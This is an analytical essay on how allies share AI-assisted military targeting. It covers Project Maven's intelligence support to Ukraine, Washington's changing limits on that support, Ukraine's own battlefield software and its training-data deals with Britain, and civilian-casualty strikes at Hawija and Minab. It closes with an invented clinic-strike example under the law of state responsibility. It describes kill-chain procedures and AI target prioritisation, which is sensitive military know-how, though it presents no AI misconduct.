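Some of the locations came through Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to drone video and other intelligence. Its main product, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, is the Maven Smart System, and NATO later bought its own version. The 18th Airborne Corps had helped to develop the system during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. The unit that went to Wiesbaden therefore knew the software unusually well.

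Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, described the war in Ukraine as a turning point for the programme in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). She said that Maven "still wasn't good enough" but that the Americans could see how helpful it was. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, reports that Maven supplied locations to Ukraine on an industrial scale and cost $1 million a month in cloud computing. It quotes her remark that the United States sometimes seemed to be "all but punching co-ordinates into the weapons systems themselves".

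*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from 2024, also says that the United States used Maven to help Ukraine locate Russian forces. It puts the system's accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they compare the software with people working without it, whereas analysts at Wiesbaden worked with it. Even so, the figures suggest that early in the war somebody had to check Maven's findings before they went to Ukraine. It is unclear how many of the locations an algorithm first identified and how many an analyst did.

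Maven influenced more than the choice of targets. Manson told Hendrix that it also took in social media, including videos of explosions posted by the public. The Americans used these data to judge whether people in parts of Ukraine were losing the will to resist. This helped them decide where to direct their support and where Ukraine could best send scarce troops and ammunition. A Ukrainian general who never saw that analysis might still have received more American help on one part of the front than on another because of it.

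Manson also asked Maven's developers where people took part in a decision that could end in a strike, and they counted six points. With Maven, software replaced the person at three of them and left a person only supervising at a fourth, while a commander still made the final decision. This was the American process as Manson found it in 2023 and 2024. If the staff at Wiesbaden worked in a similar way, all the automated steps came before anything reached the Ukrainian commander, who alone had authority to order the strike.

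Ukraine also had some of this technology itself. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir tool that combines commercial satellite images, heat sensors and drone footage, and lets users request a view of a particular place at a particular time. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, claimed that the company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. This claim is best treated as advertising, since Karp was selling the software and Ukrainian gunners also had other software.

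### Why officials said "points of interest"

American officials avoided the word "target". They called the location of a Russian unit a "point of interest" and an aircraft or missile a "track of interest". By Jones's account, the rules behind this vocabulary were meant to make Russian retaliation against NATO less likely, and the wording also let Washington deny involvement. One American official told the New York Times that anyone asked whether they had passed a target to the Ukrainians could truthfully answer no.

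The new name did not change the contents of the message. Coordinates alone are information that a Ukrainian commander might use either to avoid a Russian unit or to attack it, but a priority level is advice about what to hit first. By sending both, the task force was still recommending targets under the new name.

Officials had a better argument when they said that Ukraine made the decision, and the sinking of the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, supports it. In April 2022, during a routine call, American naval officers identified a ship in the Black Sea as the Moskva. The Ukrainians acknowledged the information and soon afterwards sank the ship with missiles. Jones reports that American officials were angry and alarmed because Ukraine had not told them it planned to attack, but the United States continued to share the positions of Russian ships.

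The argument is weaker for Russian generals. The White House had forbidden staff to share the whereabouts of Russia's most senior leaders, and the Pentagon denied providing intelligence in order to kill generals on the battlefield. But the United States was reportedly passing on the locations of mobile headquarters, where generals work. Even if the Pentagon's denial was accurate about the purpose of the intelligence, as it may have been, the intelligence could still have helped Ukraine kill generals.

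For some later strikes, the term "points of interest" was misleading. During Ukraine's campaign against Russian forces in Crimea, American and British officers oversaw almost every part of each missile strike, including the coordinates and the flight path. In September 2024 the CIA helped Ukraine attack an ammunition depot at Toropets in Russia, 290 miles from the Ukrainian border. Its officers described the depot's weak points and the air defences on the way, calculated how many drones Ukraine would need and plotted their routes. Ukraine carried out the attack and could have declined to, but the Americans had made most of the choices that a targeting staff normally makes. A European intelligence chief said NATO officials at Wiesbaden were "part of the kill chain now", meaning the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

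Whether such help makes a state legally responsible for the strike is a separate question. The official wording is a good description of who decided to strike the Moskva, but a poor one of who decided to strike Toropets.

### What Washington could refuse

The United States had no representative with a red card in Ukraine's chain of command, and it didn't need one because it could refuse to supply a target's location. It changed its rules on what to supply several times. The table follows Jones's account.

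| Date | What Washington newly allowed | What it still refused |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Faster sharing of Russian troop movements, often within an hour | Data for attacks to retake Donbas or Crimea |
| April 2022 | Data for strikes on Russian forces in Donbas and Crimea | Data for strikes inside Russia |
| October 2022 | Positions of Russian ships beyond Crimea's territorial waters, and CIA help with drone strikes on the port of Sevastopol | Data for strikes inside Russia |
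| May 2024 | Use of American weapons across the border near Kharkiv | Long-range strikes inside Russia |
| September 2024 | CIA help with the drone attack on Toropets, under an exception called a "variance" | Similar help without case-by-case approval |

Each refusal was narrower than the last, usually because the fighting had moved or Ukraine was struggling. The United States could still refuse throughout the war, but it found this harder as the war went on because each refusal visibly harmed Ukrainian troops.

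The United States had a physical means of control over one weapon, HIMARS, a lorry-mounted launcher for guided rockets that it began to supply in mid-2022. The task force reviewed Ukraine's target lists for HIMARS, advised on where to put the launchers and suggested when to fire. The New York Times reported that Ukrainian crews were supposed to use only coordinates from the Americans, and that they needed an electronic key card to fire, which the Americans could deactivate at any time. Unlike a red card, the key card would have let one government disable another's launcher in the middle of a battle. No one has shown that the United States can do the same to an allied F-35.

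The United States introduced a formal approval procedure for longer-range missiles. In November 2024 Biden allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS, an American ballistic missile with a range of about 300 kilometres, into Russia. The Pentagon withdrew much of that permission under Donald Trump. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had had the final say over each such strike since late spring, and that the Pentagon had refused at least one Ukrainian request.

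The same procedure covered the Storm Shadow cruise missiles that Britain had given Ukraine, because they depended on American targeting data. An official in Washington could therefore block a strike that Britain had approved and Ukraine had ordered. The newspaper reported in October 2025 that this authority had passed to General Alexus Grynkewich, the top American commander in Europe, and that Ukraine had then hit a factory in Russia's Bryansk region with Storm Shadows. Trump called the report false and said the United States had nothing to do with those missiles.

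### The suspension of March 2025

The United States has once cut off intelligence to Ukraine to pressure it. After Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of cameras at the White House on 28 February 2025, Trump paused arms deliveries on 3 March. Two days later the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that Washington had paused intelligence as well. On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. In the same joint statement, the United States agreed to immediately lift the intelligence pause, which had lasted about a week.

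Officials gave conflicting accounts of how complete the pause was, and some said warnings of incoming attacks continued. But the pause did extend to images from privately owned satellites. Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed on 7 March that the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to the government programme that supplied it with commercial images.

The effect on the fighting is much harder to measure. Russian troops recaptured the town of Sudzha, the centre of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, in the days around the end of the pause. Without American data, Ukraine would have struggled to aim its guided rockets at the advancing troops. But Russian drones had been attacking Ukraine's only good supply road for weeks, and the Ukrainian position was already poor. The pause probably made it worse but can't explain the whole defeat.

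Ukraine accepted Washington's proposal within days of the cutoff, so the pressure appears to have worked quickly. Speed is the main way that withholding targets differs from withholding software such as F-35 threat data, because the coordinates of a Russian rocket launcher may be worthless within hours. If an ally stops sending results, a country that received only those results is left with what it can find itself.

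### Ukraine's own targets and its own software

Ukraine could find many targets itself, and it never let the United States choose all of them. In the first months of the war, it often kept its detailed plans from the Americans because it feared they would see its weaknesses and lose confidence. It began sharing those plans in the summer of 2022, when it needed help with a counteroffensive. According to Jones, Ukrainian commanders had enough intelligence of their own to act more independently from that November, although American officers still watched for anything that might widen the war.

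Ukraine carried out some attacks against American wishes. It struck Russian oil refineries, and in 2024 it hit radar stations that warn Russia of nuclear missiles, which alarmed American officials because Russia might have read the attacks as preparation for a more serious one. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded the Kursk region without telling the Americans first. The Biden administration objected to some of these operations but did not cut off intelligence over them. It could veto strikes that needed American data or weapons, but Ukraine could avoid a veto by using its own drones.

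Ukrainian software made this easier. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Kropyva, which a volunteer group developed in 2014. A scout enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps calculate the ballistics. Reportedly, 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it. Another Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, shares enemy locations among units in real time.

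The broadest of these systems is Delta, the Ukrainian army's battle-management software, which also grew out of volunteer work. It puts friendly and enemy positions, drone video, satellite images and scouts' reports on one digital map. The defence ministry announced in August 2025 that forces at every level were using it. When coordinates arrived from Wiesbaden, a Ukrainian officer could use Delta to compare them with what Ukrainian units had seen nearby, at least close to the front.

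Ukraine can change Delta without asking another government for the source code, which puts it in a stronger position than Canada has with NORAD's American software. Its independence is limited because many front-line units connect through Starlink, an American company's satellite network, and some of the best images come from American satellites. During the suspension of March 2025, Delta kept running but with less information.

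### Opening Ukraine's battlefield data to allies

By 2026 Ukraine also had four years of wartime drone footage that its allies lacked, and its staff had labelled millions of the images. In January the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies would be able to train AI on this material. The Decoder reported that he wanted to use it to bargain for international support. The same month, according to *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026), Ukraine and Palantir introduced a secure "Dataroom" where Ukrainian companies could train and test their algorithms.

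On 12 March, Fedorov announced a cabinet resolution that set up the scheme for allies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that the Ukrainian government, Ukrainian companies and eligible allies can now jointly train models for semi-autonomous weapons. This joint training is much closer to co-development than anything at Wiesbaden. In CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, Fedorov says that partners get real data from modern warfare and Ukraine gets "faster progress in the development of autonomous systems" in return.

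Britain was the first foreign country to gain access to the main platform, Avengers AI Labs, under an agreement that Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed in Kyiv on 24 August. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the data as images from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says that models trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, a figure that does not include false alarms.

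The published terms are clearest about the data:

- **Who may use it.** Up to 12 British defence companies may train models on 5 million frames, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. The August agreement also covers researchers.
- **Where it stays.** The companies work inside Ukraine's protected system, and the data may not leave it.
- **What it is for.** Companies may train and test AI systems. The Jerusalem Post's *UK, Ukraine sign AI defense partnership linked to battlefield technology* reports that the wider partnership will concentrate first on defence and national security.
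- **Who owns the result.** It is less clear who owns a model that a British company has trained on Ukrainian images, or whether Ukraine could object to its sale to a third country.

The last point matters most for control of later strikes because, if a company may take its finished model home, British forces could use it under British orders. As with a model from an AUKUS partner, they would have to test it themselves before relying on it anywhere unlike Ukraine.

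The arrangement gives Ukraine some of the power that Washington had over it in 2025. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as strategic leverage. Ukraine has this leverage because both armies keep changing their drones and camouflage, so a company that lost access would soon be training on outdated images. But the leverage is weaker than Washington's, because a British model would keep working for months without new Ukrainian images and companies can look for footage elsewhere. In June 2026 the American firm Enabled Intelligence was preparing to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

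Ukraine and Britain are also building drones together. In September 2025 Britain announced that it would mass-produce Octopus, an interceptor that Ukraine had designed with help from British specialists to shoot down Russian attack drones, and send Ukraine thousands of them a month. Britain controls a large part of the supply, so it could weaken Ukraine's air defence by slowing production, but it would have no say over which drones Ukrainian crews shot down.

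Information from the war now flows back into American software too. In April 2026 the American group at Wiesbaden (SAG-U) and its NATO counterpart (NSATU) were inviting staff to use a Maven language-model tool to search for lessons from Ukraine, according to their *Weekly Ukraine Insights Bulletin* (2026). An American officer planning for another war may therefore get advice based partly on Ukrainian soldiers' reports, with no Ukrainian having a say in how the tool uses them.

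## Hawija 2015 and Minab 2026: who answered for two strikes that killed civilians

In Ukraine, American officers supplied target locations and Ukrainian crews fired. The Americans and the Dutch divided the work similarly in Iraq in June 2015, when Dutch pilots bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija that American intelligence had identified. The strike killed at least 70 civilians. In February 2026, on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 100 children.

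Neither strike is known to have involved jointly developed AI. Hawija is the closer parallel to joint development, because the Netherlands acted on an ally's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence for them. At Minab, the data, the officers and the missile appear to have been American, so the case mainly shows what can go wrong when a state acts without relying on an ally.

### How the Hawija target reached the Dutch

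The fullest account of the Hawija strike comes from an official Dutch inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025). The Netherlands belonged to an American-led coalition against the jihadist group ISIS, which had held Hawija since June 2014 and was using armoured car bombs to attack towns and checkpoints.

American analysts located a group of warehouses in December 2014 and watched them until May. A targeting team at an air base in Virginia had four intelligence reports describing the site as a car-bomb workshop and weapons store, and American bomb specialists thought the drive-through warehouses fitted this use. In 13 sets of images taken up to April, analysts saw activity only three times. The CIA confirmed the target based on four human sources but noted a risk to civilians in "the adjacent residential neighbourhood".

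The coalition allowed only strikes that were expected to kill no civilians. The team in Virginia first proposed five 500-pound bombs, but the risk to civilians was too high. Planners then switched to one 500-pound bomb and five 250-pound precision bombs. They expected this mix to kill one civilian, a guard, during the day and none at night.

That estimate of zero left out the main danger of bombing an explosives factory, which is that the bomb will set off the explosives inside. The American method for estimating civilian harm doesn't count these secondary explosions. Under the doctrine, the commander was supposed to consider them, but the commission found no sign that anyone had estimated how much explosive the warehouses held. Surveillance had picked up home-made explosives about six times in April and May, but without quantities.

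American officers later told the commission that nothing had pointed to such a large stock, and that decades of strikes on bomb factories in Iraq and Afghanistan had never caused an explosion of this size. That experience explains why the size surprised them, but it is a poor reason for treating the stock as absent.

On 29 May a coalition board in Qatar accepted the site as a military target. Its papers listed only the warehouses on either side as possible collateral damage. Three hours later the coalition's American commander, Lieutenant General Terry, approved the target at a separate American board in Kuwait. The Dutch officers involved could not identify this second board when the commission asked them about it. Iraqi commanders also consented, but the commission could not establish when.

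Only the United States and the Netherlands had the 250-pound bombs, and the Americans were probably using theirs in Syria. On 31 May the air headquarters in Qatar asked the Dutch to carry out the attack.

### What the red card could and could not stop

Two Dutch officers in Qatar held the red card, the power to refuse a strike by Dutch aircraft, and used it to bargain over the timing of the attack. The attack was planned for 21:00. The officers objected that people would be outdoors then in the cooler air, and one of them recalled that worshippers might walk home from a mosque through the industrial zone. The American planner resisted because a later attack meant rescheduling a tanker aircraft, but agreed to move it to 23:58.

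The commission judged that the officers had acted carefully on this point. It is good evidence that a red card can change a plan when its holder knows something relevant.

But the holders did not know enough about the site. One of them told the commission that there had been no residential area within a few hundred metres. People lived in the industrial zone itself, and displaced families had joined them. Attacking at midnight protected passers-by but not the people sleeping next to the warehouses.

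The Netherlands also sent no intelligence officer or lawyer to Qatar to support the red card holders, although the United States had told its partners what staff they would need there. These specialists might have asked better questions. The commander of the Dutch detachment, in Jordan, relied entirely on the American information. He said the Netherlands would attack a target if the Americans considered it good enough.

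Dutch military intelligence had already warned the chief of defence in an October 2014 memo that Dutch staff could not see the data behind American targets, according to an addendum by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026). Full intelligence went only to the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That same month, a Dutch officer in Qatar who was reviewing another strike wrote that he had to take the civilian-harm calculation on trust because he was not allowed to see it.

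A better intelligence position would have required dozens of extra posts, several million euros and up to a year. The government had already told parliament how many troops it would send, and the intelligence service could not spare people from other missions. Its staff joined the targeting work in Qatar only in mid-2016, a year after the Hawija strike.

Two Dutch F-16s released their bombs at two minutes past midnight on 3 June, from 8 to 16 kilometres away. The pilots could make out the warehouses but no detail on the ground. The heavy bomb failed to explode. The first of the smaller ones set off a blast unlike anything the pilots had seen, which flattened the industrial zone and part of a neighbouring district. One pilot told the commission that he had not known beforehand where the residential areas were, because his target papers did not show them.

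The commission and the Dutch government say at least 70 civilians died, while PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counts at least 85. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm representing some of the victims, the explosions damaged more than 430 homes and other buildings.

The inquiry mainly concluded that the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives and that civilians died as a result. It also found that both militaries should have known that people lived in the industrial zone. The American commander had knowingly taken a risk by attacking near a residential area on limited intelligence, although he had a strong reason to destroy car bombs that often killed civilians. The Netherlands had also knowingly taken a risk by leaving its team in Qatar short of experts.

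### What the Dutch government told parliament

Dutch commanders suspected within hours that civilians had died, but parliament and the public learned only in 2019 that Dutch aircraft had carried out the attack. The commission compared several official statements with the evidence.

| Date | What the government said | What the commission found |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | As far as it knew, Dutch strikes in Iraq had harmed no civilians | Incorrect, since the detachment commander had already reported his suspicion to The Hague |
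| November 2019 | About 70 people died, including ISIS fighters | The American figure of 70 covered civilians only |
| May 2020 | Experts had assessed the risk of secondary explosions beforehand | No trace of such an assessment |
| March 2025 | A search had just turned up missing video of the damage | The video had been in the ministry's archive, indexed and searchable, since November 2024 |

Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister at the time of the strike, also told parliament that the pilot could have called off the mission if worried about the risks. The commission found that this misled members, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). A pilot who sees only rooftops on a small screen cannot judge who is living under them.

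The Netherlands depended on the United States after the strike as well as before it. Dutch officers left the investigation to the Americans, who had the intelligence sources. The Americans finished their main report on 25 September 2015, but the Dutch defence ministry did not receive it until 22 January 2016, after repeated requests. Dutch journalists later obtained partly censored copies under the American freedom of information law.

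But the worst obstruction came from the ministry itself. A Dutch F-16 had filmed the area the morning after the attack, and from 2021 the commission repeatedly asked for the footage. In November 2022 the ministry replied that someone had judged it irrelevant and overwritten it. The footage turned up two months after the commission published its report, and showed severe damage in residential areas. In an addendum, the commission concluded that officials and soldiers had hindered its search for the truth, and that the ministry had unacceptably obstructed parliament's oversight.

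The lack of disclosure also delayed the prosecutors. Dutch rules required the detachment commander to record any suspicion of civilian deaths in his report on the attack, but he left it out because he thought only established facts belonged there. The public prosecutor therefore saw no reason to investigate, and learned of the suspicion from the ministry about eight months later.

### Compensation and the court case

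In November 2019 the defence minister promised parliament a proposal for voluntary payments to victims, their relatives or the affected communities. That month a motion of no confidence in her, the prime minister and the cabinet failed. In 2026 the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, debated the addendum, and the commission's view that compensation had been too late and too small came up again. *Nederlandse wapeninzet 2-3 juni 2015 Hawija, Irak* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), a memo, records that the defence minister at the time visited Hawija on 15 January 2026. It also lists a separate inquiry into the detachment commander's conduct.

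Eleven victims and relatives have sued the Dutch state for damages, arguing that it must pay because it carried out the attack. The state says Dutch soldiers could not have known that the bombing would hit civilians. Survivors testified in October 2023, and on 17 January 2024 the District Court of The Hague ordered the state to explain this claim further and hand over supporting documents. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* lists the case as ongoing.

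PAX reads the interim judgment to mean that a state claiming it acted lawfully must supply the information to support that claim. If higher courts and courts in later cases follow that reading, a state that relies on an ally's secret intelligence could struggle to prove its defence.

### What hit the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood next to a compound linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in Minab, about 680 miles southeast of Tehran. The strike came during school hours on 28 February 2026. Satellite images that AP (2026) reviewed in March showed most of the school in rubble, and experts said the tight pattern of damage was consistent with a targeted airstrike.

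The type of missile suggests that the United States carried out the strike. Reuters matched a video of a missile to the streets and buildings near the school (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike*). Experts told CBS News that the missile was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Israel nor Iran is known to have.

Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died, while Amnesty International USA (2026) reports more than 150 dead, 120 of them children.

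President Trump said that Iran had hit the school, but the American military's preliminary findings attributed the strike to an American "targeting error", according to two officials who spoke to The Intercept (2026). Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026) reports that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, produced the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

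In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the investigation was nearly finished. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that he called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Iran called this claim "baseless", according to The New Arab's *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion*. A base would explain why American planners were interested in the site, but not why they failed to notice a school there.

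In early July, more than 120 days after the Minab strike, AP (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, although the military had held evidence almost from the start.

### Warnings that people reportedly ignored

That month, three sources gave CNN a more troubling account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". Because the sources are anonymous, their account needs confirmation from the investigation's findings.

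If it is true, people overrode a software warning, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. A platform could instead hold back a target until someone had looked at a recent picture, though this would cause delay. In a jointly built system, the partners would have to agree on which warnings a user may dismiss, and a state in a hurry might want looser rules than its ally.

### What is known about AI's part

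American forces used AI to help choose targets in this war. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the Maven Smart System, running Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, helped generate and prioritise targets. Buzatu (2026) cites a Washington Post report in *Bombing Clouds* that AI-enabled systems supported strikes on roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

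None of this establishes that AI selected the school as a target. Maven might have ranked a target already in an old database, or officers might have prepared the coordinates without Maven. The reported cause, outdated data that nobody checked, could have led to the strike without AI. AI could still have contributed indirectly by producing targets faster than staff could verify them.

Buzatu estimates that even if the software had produced only 500 recommendations in a day, reviewing each one for 15 to 30 minutes would have taken 125 to 250 hours of work, or about 16 to 32 people across three shifts. She adds that commanders, lawyers and technical staff would also be needed, and that public reports describe no review on that scale. But 32 reviewers are not many for a command fighting a major war, so a shortage of people is a weak excuse if a proper check did not happen.

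The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights on 16 September 2026, which Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

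Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers in testimony to worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions. The last question is relevant to Minab, because an audit trail could show whether software proposed the school as a target, who saw the warnings and who dismissed them. But his testimony was about military AI in general and is not evidence of what happened at Minab.

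### An American strike in a joint campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together, but every step of the Minab strike that investigators and reporters have identified was American. An American agency held the data, American officers produced the coordinates, and the missile was a type that Israel is not known to own. American companies also make Maven and Claude, the AI systems named in accounts of the American campaign.

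These findings concern one strike and do not show how the two governments divided targets and command across the rest of Iran. Allies can split a campaign by region, target type or hour, which liaison officers can arrange with a simple list. Allies can also share intelligence while each approves its own attacks. A joint campaign therefore does not prove that the allies shared a target list, and it is even weaker evidence that they built software together. Neither the two governments' January statement on AI nor the bill on Israeli technology then before Congress is evidence that a shared system was in use on the day of the strike.

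### What each state could have checked

Dependence on the United States explains only part of what the Dutch missed. The Netherlands could not question the CIA's informants or measure the explosives inside the warehouses, but it could have found the houses. The commission's report reproduces a satellite picture of the site taken two weeks before the attack. A Dutch analyst with a similar picture and some knowledge of the town could have asked who lived there.

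The United States had far more ways to check at Minab. It owned the data and could presumably have ordered a new image of the compound. National control of the whole process made a check possible but did not ensure that anyone did one.

Investigators have also had very different access. The Dutch commission could interview officers, visit Hawija and question American officials by video link, but it never learned how long the Americans had watched the site or what the four intelligence reports were based on, because its copies had these sources blacked out. The American military is investigating itself over Minab and should be able to see every log and image, but by July the public had only leaks. After a mistaken strike with jointly built AI, an inquiry might need logs from two defence ministries and a company, any of which could delay it as the Dutch ministry did.

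Both governments could blame someone else's data. The Dutch state has told the court that its soldiers could not have known, but the commission's findings weaken that defence, since the Netherlands had chosen to go without the experts who might have told them. Central Command's officers relied on data from another agency of their own government. If the warnings were as CNN's sources describe them, those officers had even less reason to trust the data, because the platform had prompted them to check it again.

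## Which state is legally responsible when jointly built software recommends an unlawful strike

After a mistaken strike using jointly built software, a government could blame an ally's code as well as its data. International law has rules on which state is responsible for a wrongful act, but no court seems to have applied them to a shared targeting system.

The main text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. It isn't a treaty, and the commission asked the UN General Assembly only to take note of the articles and to consider a convention later. But lawyers widely regard the articles as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

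This section uses one invented example throughout. States A and B each own half of a program that scores buildings by how likely they are to be enemy command posts. B supplies satellite images and has just sent an update. A is at war with a third state, C, but B is not. The program ranks a building with a generator and a radio mast first. A's commander approves an attack within two minutes, although a drone overhead could have shown ambulances in the yard. The building is a clinic, and the attack kills 30 civilians.

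### Whether the strike broke the law

A state is responsible for an act that counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. Neither test depends on who owns the software. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that international law has no general rule making states responsible for their objects, only special rules for things such as spacecraft. B's half share in the software therefore doesn't make it responsible for the strike on the clinic.

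A's breach is fairly clear, because its commander could have looked at the drone picture and did not. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examines what this duty demands when a weapon selects its own targets. When software only recommends a strike, the duty remains with the people who plan and approve the attack. They may rely on automated tools, but Blanchard and Bruun stress that the law limits this reliance.

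The answer could change if there had been no drone and the commander had made every possible check. Pacholska argues that an attack on civilians may break no rule if it results from an honest and reasonable mistake. One of the few rulings on the point came in 2005 from a commission judging claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia. It accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed Ethiopian civilian property, but declined to hold Eritrea responsible without evidence of deliberate targeting or other unlawful conduct. Other scholars think the ban on attacking civilians applies whatever the attacker believed, so the defence of mistake is uncertain.

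### The commander acts for state A

Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility attributes the conduct of state organs, including armies, to the state. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) applies this rule to the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armed forces and concludes that hostilities they conduct with the aid of AI are acts of their states. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even when an officer disobeys instructions, so a state could not escape responsibility by showing that its own rules had required the commander to check the drone picture.

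Legal scholars disagree about whether AI makes it harder to attribute a violation to a state. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution depends on human conduct that helped cause the violation. An officer who receives recommendations too fast to assess them may approve each one without really influencing the result. In that case, Boutin would look to the officials who decided to adopt and deploy the system, since they had time to ask about its limits.

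Pacholska thinks AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, because the law doesn't require proof that a particular person caused the harm. The commander's decision to use the system is enough. On this view, any gap comes from the older uncertainty about honest mistakes, which would also arise if a human lookout had supplied the wrong information.

Both would hold A responsible. Pacholska's reasoning is closer to Article 4, which contains no test of how much an officer's approval mattered. Boutin's is more useful for finding out what went wrong, because it leads an inquiry to whoever bought an untested system or accepted a bad default. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a related criticism of the debate on Minab, arguing that asking only whether AI misidentified the school treats the software as a separate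 source of error, when it is one part of a larger system of people and technology. In a joint programme, that system includes people who work for B.

Pacholska suggests that a future weapon that could act beyond human control be treated as an agent of the state that fields it. Boutin worries that this would support claims that machines have legal personality. A program that ranks buildings for a commander doesn't raise that problem.

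### If B's staff run the system

Suppose five soldiers from B operate the program inside A's headquarters. Article 6 makes a state responsible for personnel it borrows from another state, but the International Law Commission's commentary requires that they work under the borrowing state's "exclusive direction and control", and not on instructions from home. One of the Commission's examples is a medical unit placed under another country's orders during an epidemic. Another is a British consul in Persia who lost some papers while temporarily in charge of the French consulate. An arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for the consul's negligence.

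Coalition soldiers will seldom meet this condition. NATO members, for example, keep full command of the troops they lend. The commission's commentary says that forces sent to help another state still act for their own state if they remain under its authority.

B's soldiers would therefore normally act for B, so if one of them deleted a warning that the building was a clinic, the deletion would be B's act. B would be responsible only if it had also broken an obligation of its own. That might not be hard to show, because a soldier who prepares a target arguably helps plan the attack and so shares the duty to verify the target.

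A and B might instead create a joint targeting cell that took its orders from both governments. The commission says the conduct of a joint organ is attributable to each state it serves. NORAD, whose commander answers to both Canada and the United States, is probably the closest existing example. The articles do not cover the responsibility of international organisations, so an organisation like the one that manages GCAP would fall under separate rules.

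Company engineers are in a different position from soldiers, and B does not become responsible for them simply by paying for their work. B is responsible under Article 5 for a company that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and under Article 8 for people who in fact act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If B's defence ministry ordered a contractor to install the update, the installation would probably count as B's act.

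### Whether B directed or controlled A

Article 17 covers a state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act. A finding under this article would be the most serious one against B, which would then be responsible for the deaths at the clinic and not only for its own help. The commentary reproduced in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act* defines control as "domination over the commission of wrongful conduct", which is much more than oversight or influence. Its example is the Italian police in Rome, who worked under German control during the Second World War occupation.

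B's update moved the clinic up a list, but A's commander remained free to reject it. Even the ability to switch the program off would not make B responsible, because under the commentary an unused power to interfere is not enough. By the same reasoning, the electronic key cards that could disable Ukraine's American rocket launchers did not make Washington responsible for every rocket fired. The later requirement that Washington approve each long-range missile strike comes closer to control, but approving a Ukrainian plan still looks more like oversight than domination.

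A finding against B would not normally excuse A. According to the commentary, a state cannot plead superior orders and must refuse a direction that would breach its obligations.

### What counts as helping an unlawful strike

Article 16, on aid or assistance, is the rule most likely to apply to B. It would make B responsible for its help and leave A responsible for the strike. According to Milanovic's *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (2021), it is fairly settled that the help must have contributed significantly but need not have been essential, and that shared intelligence can qualify. B's images and update would probably meet this test, since they put the clinic at the top of the list.

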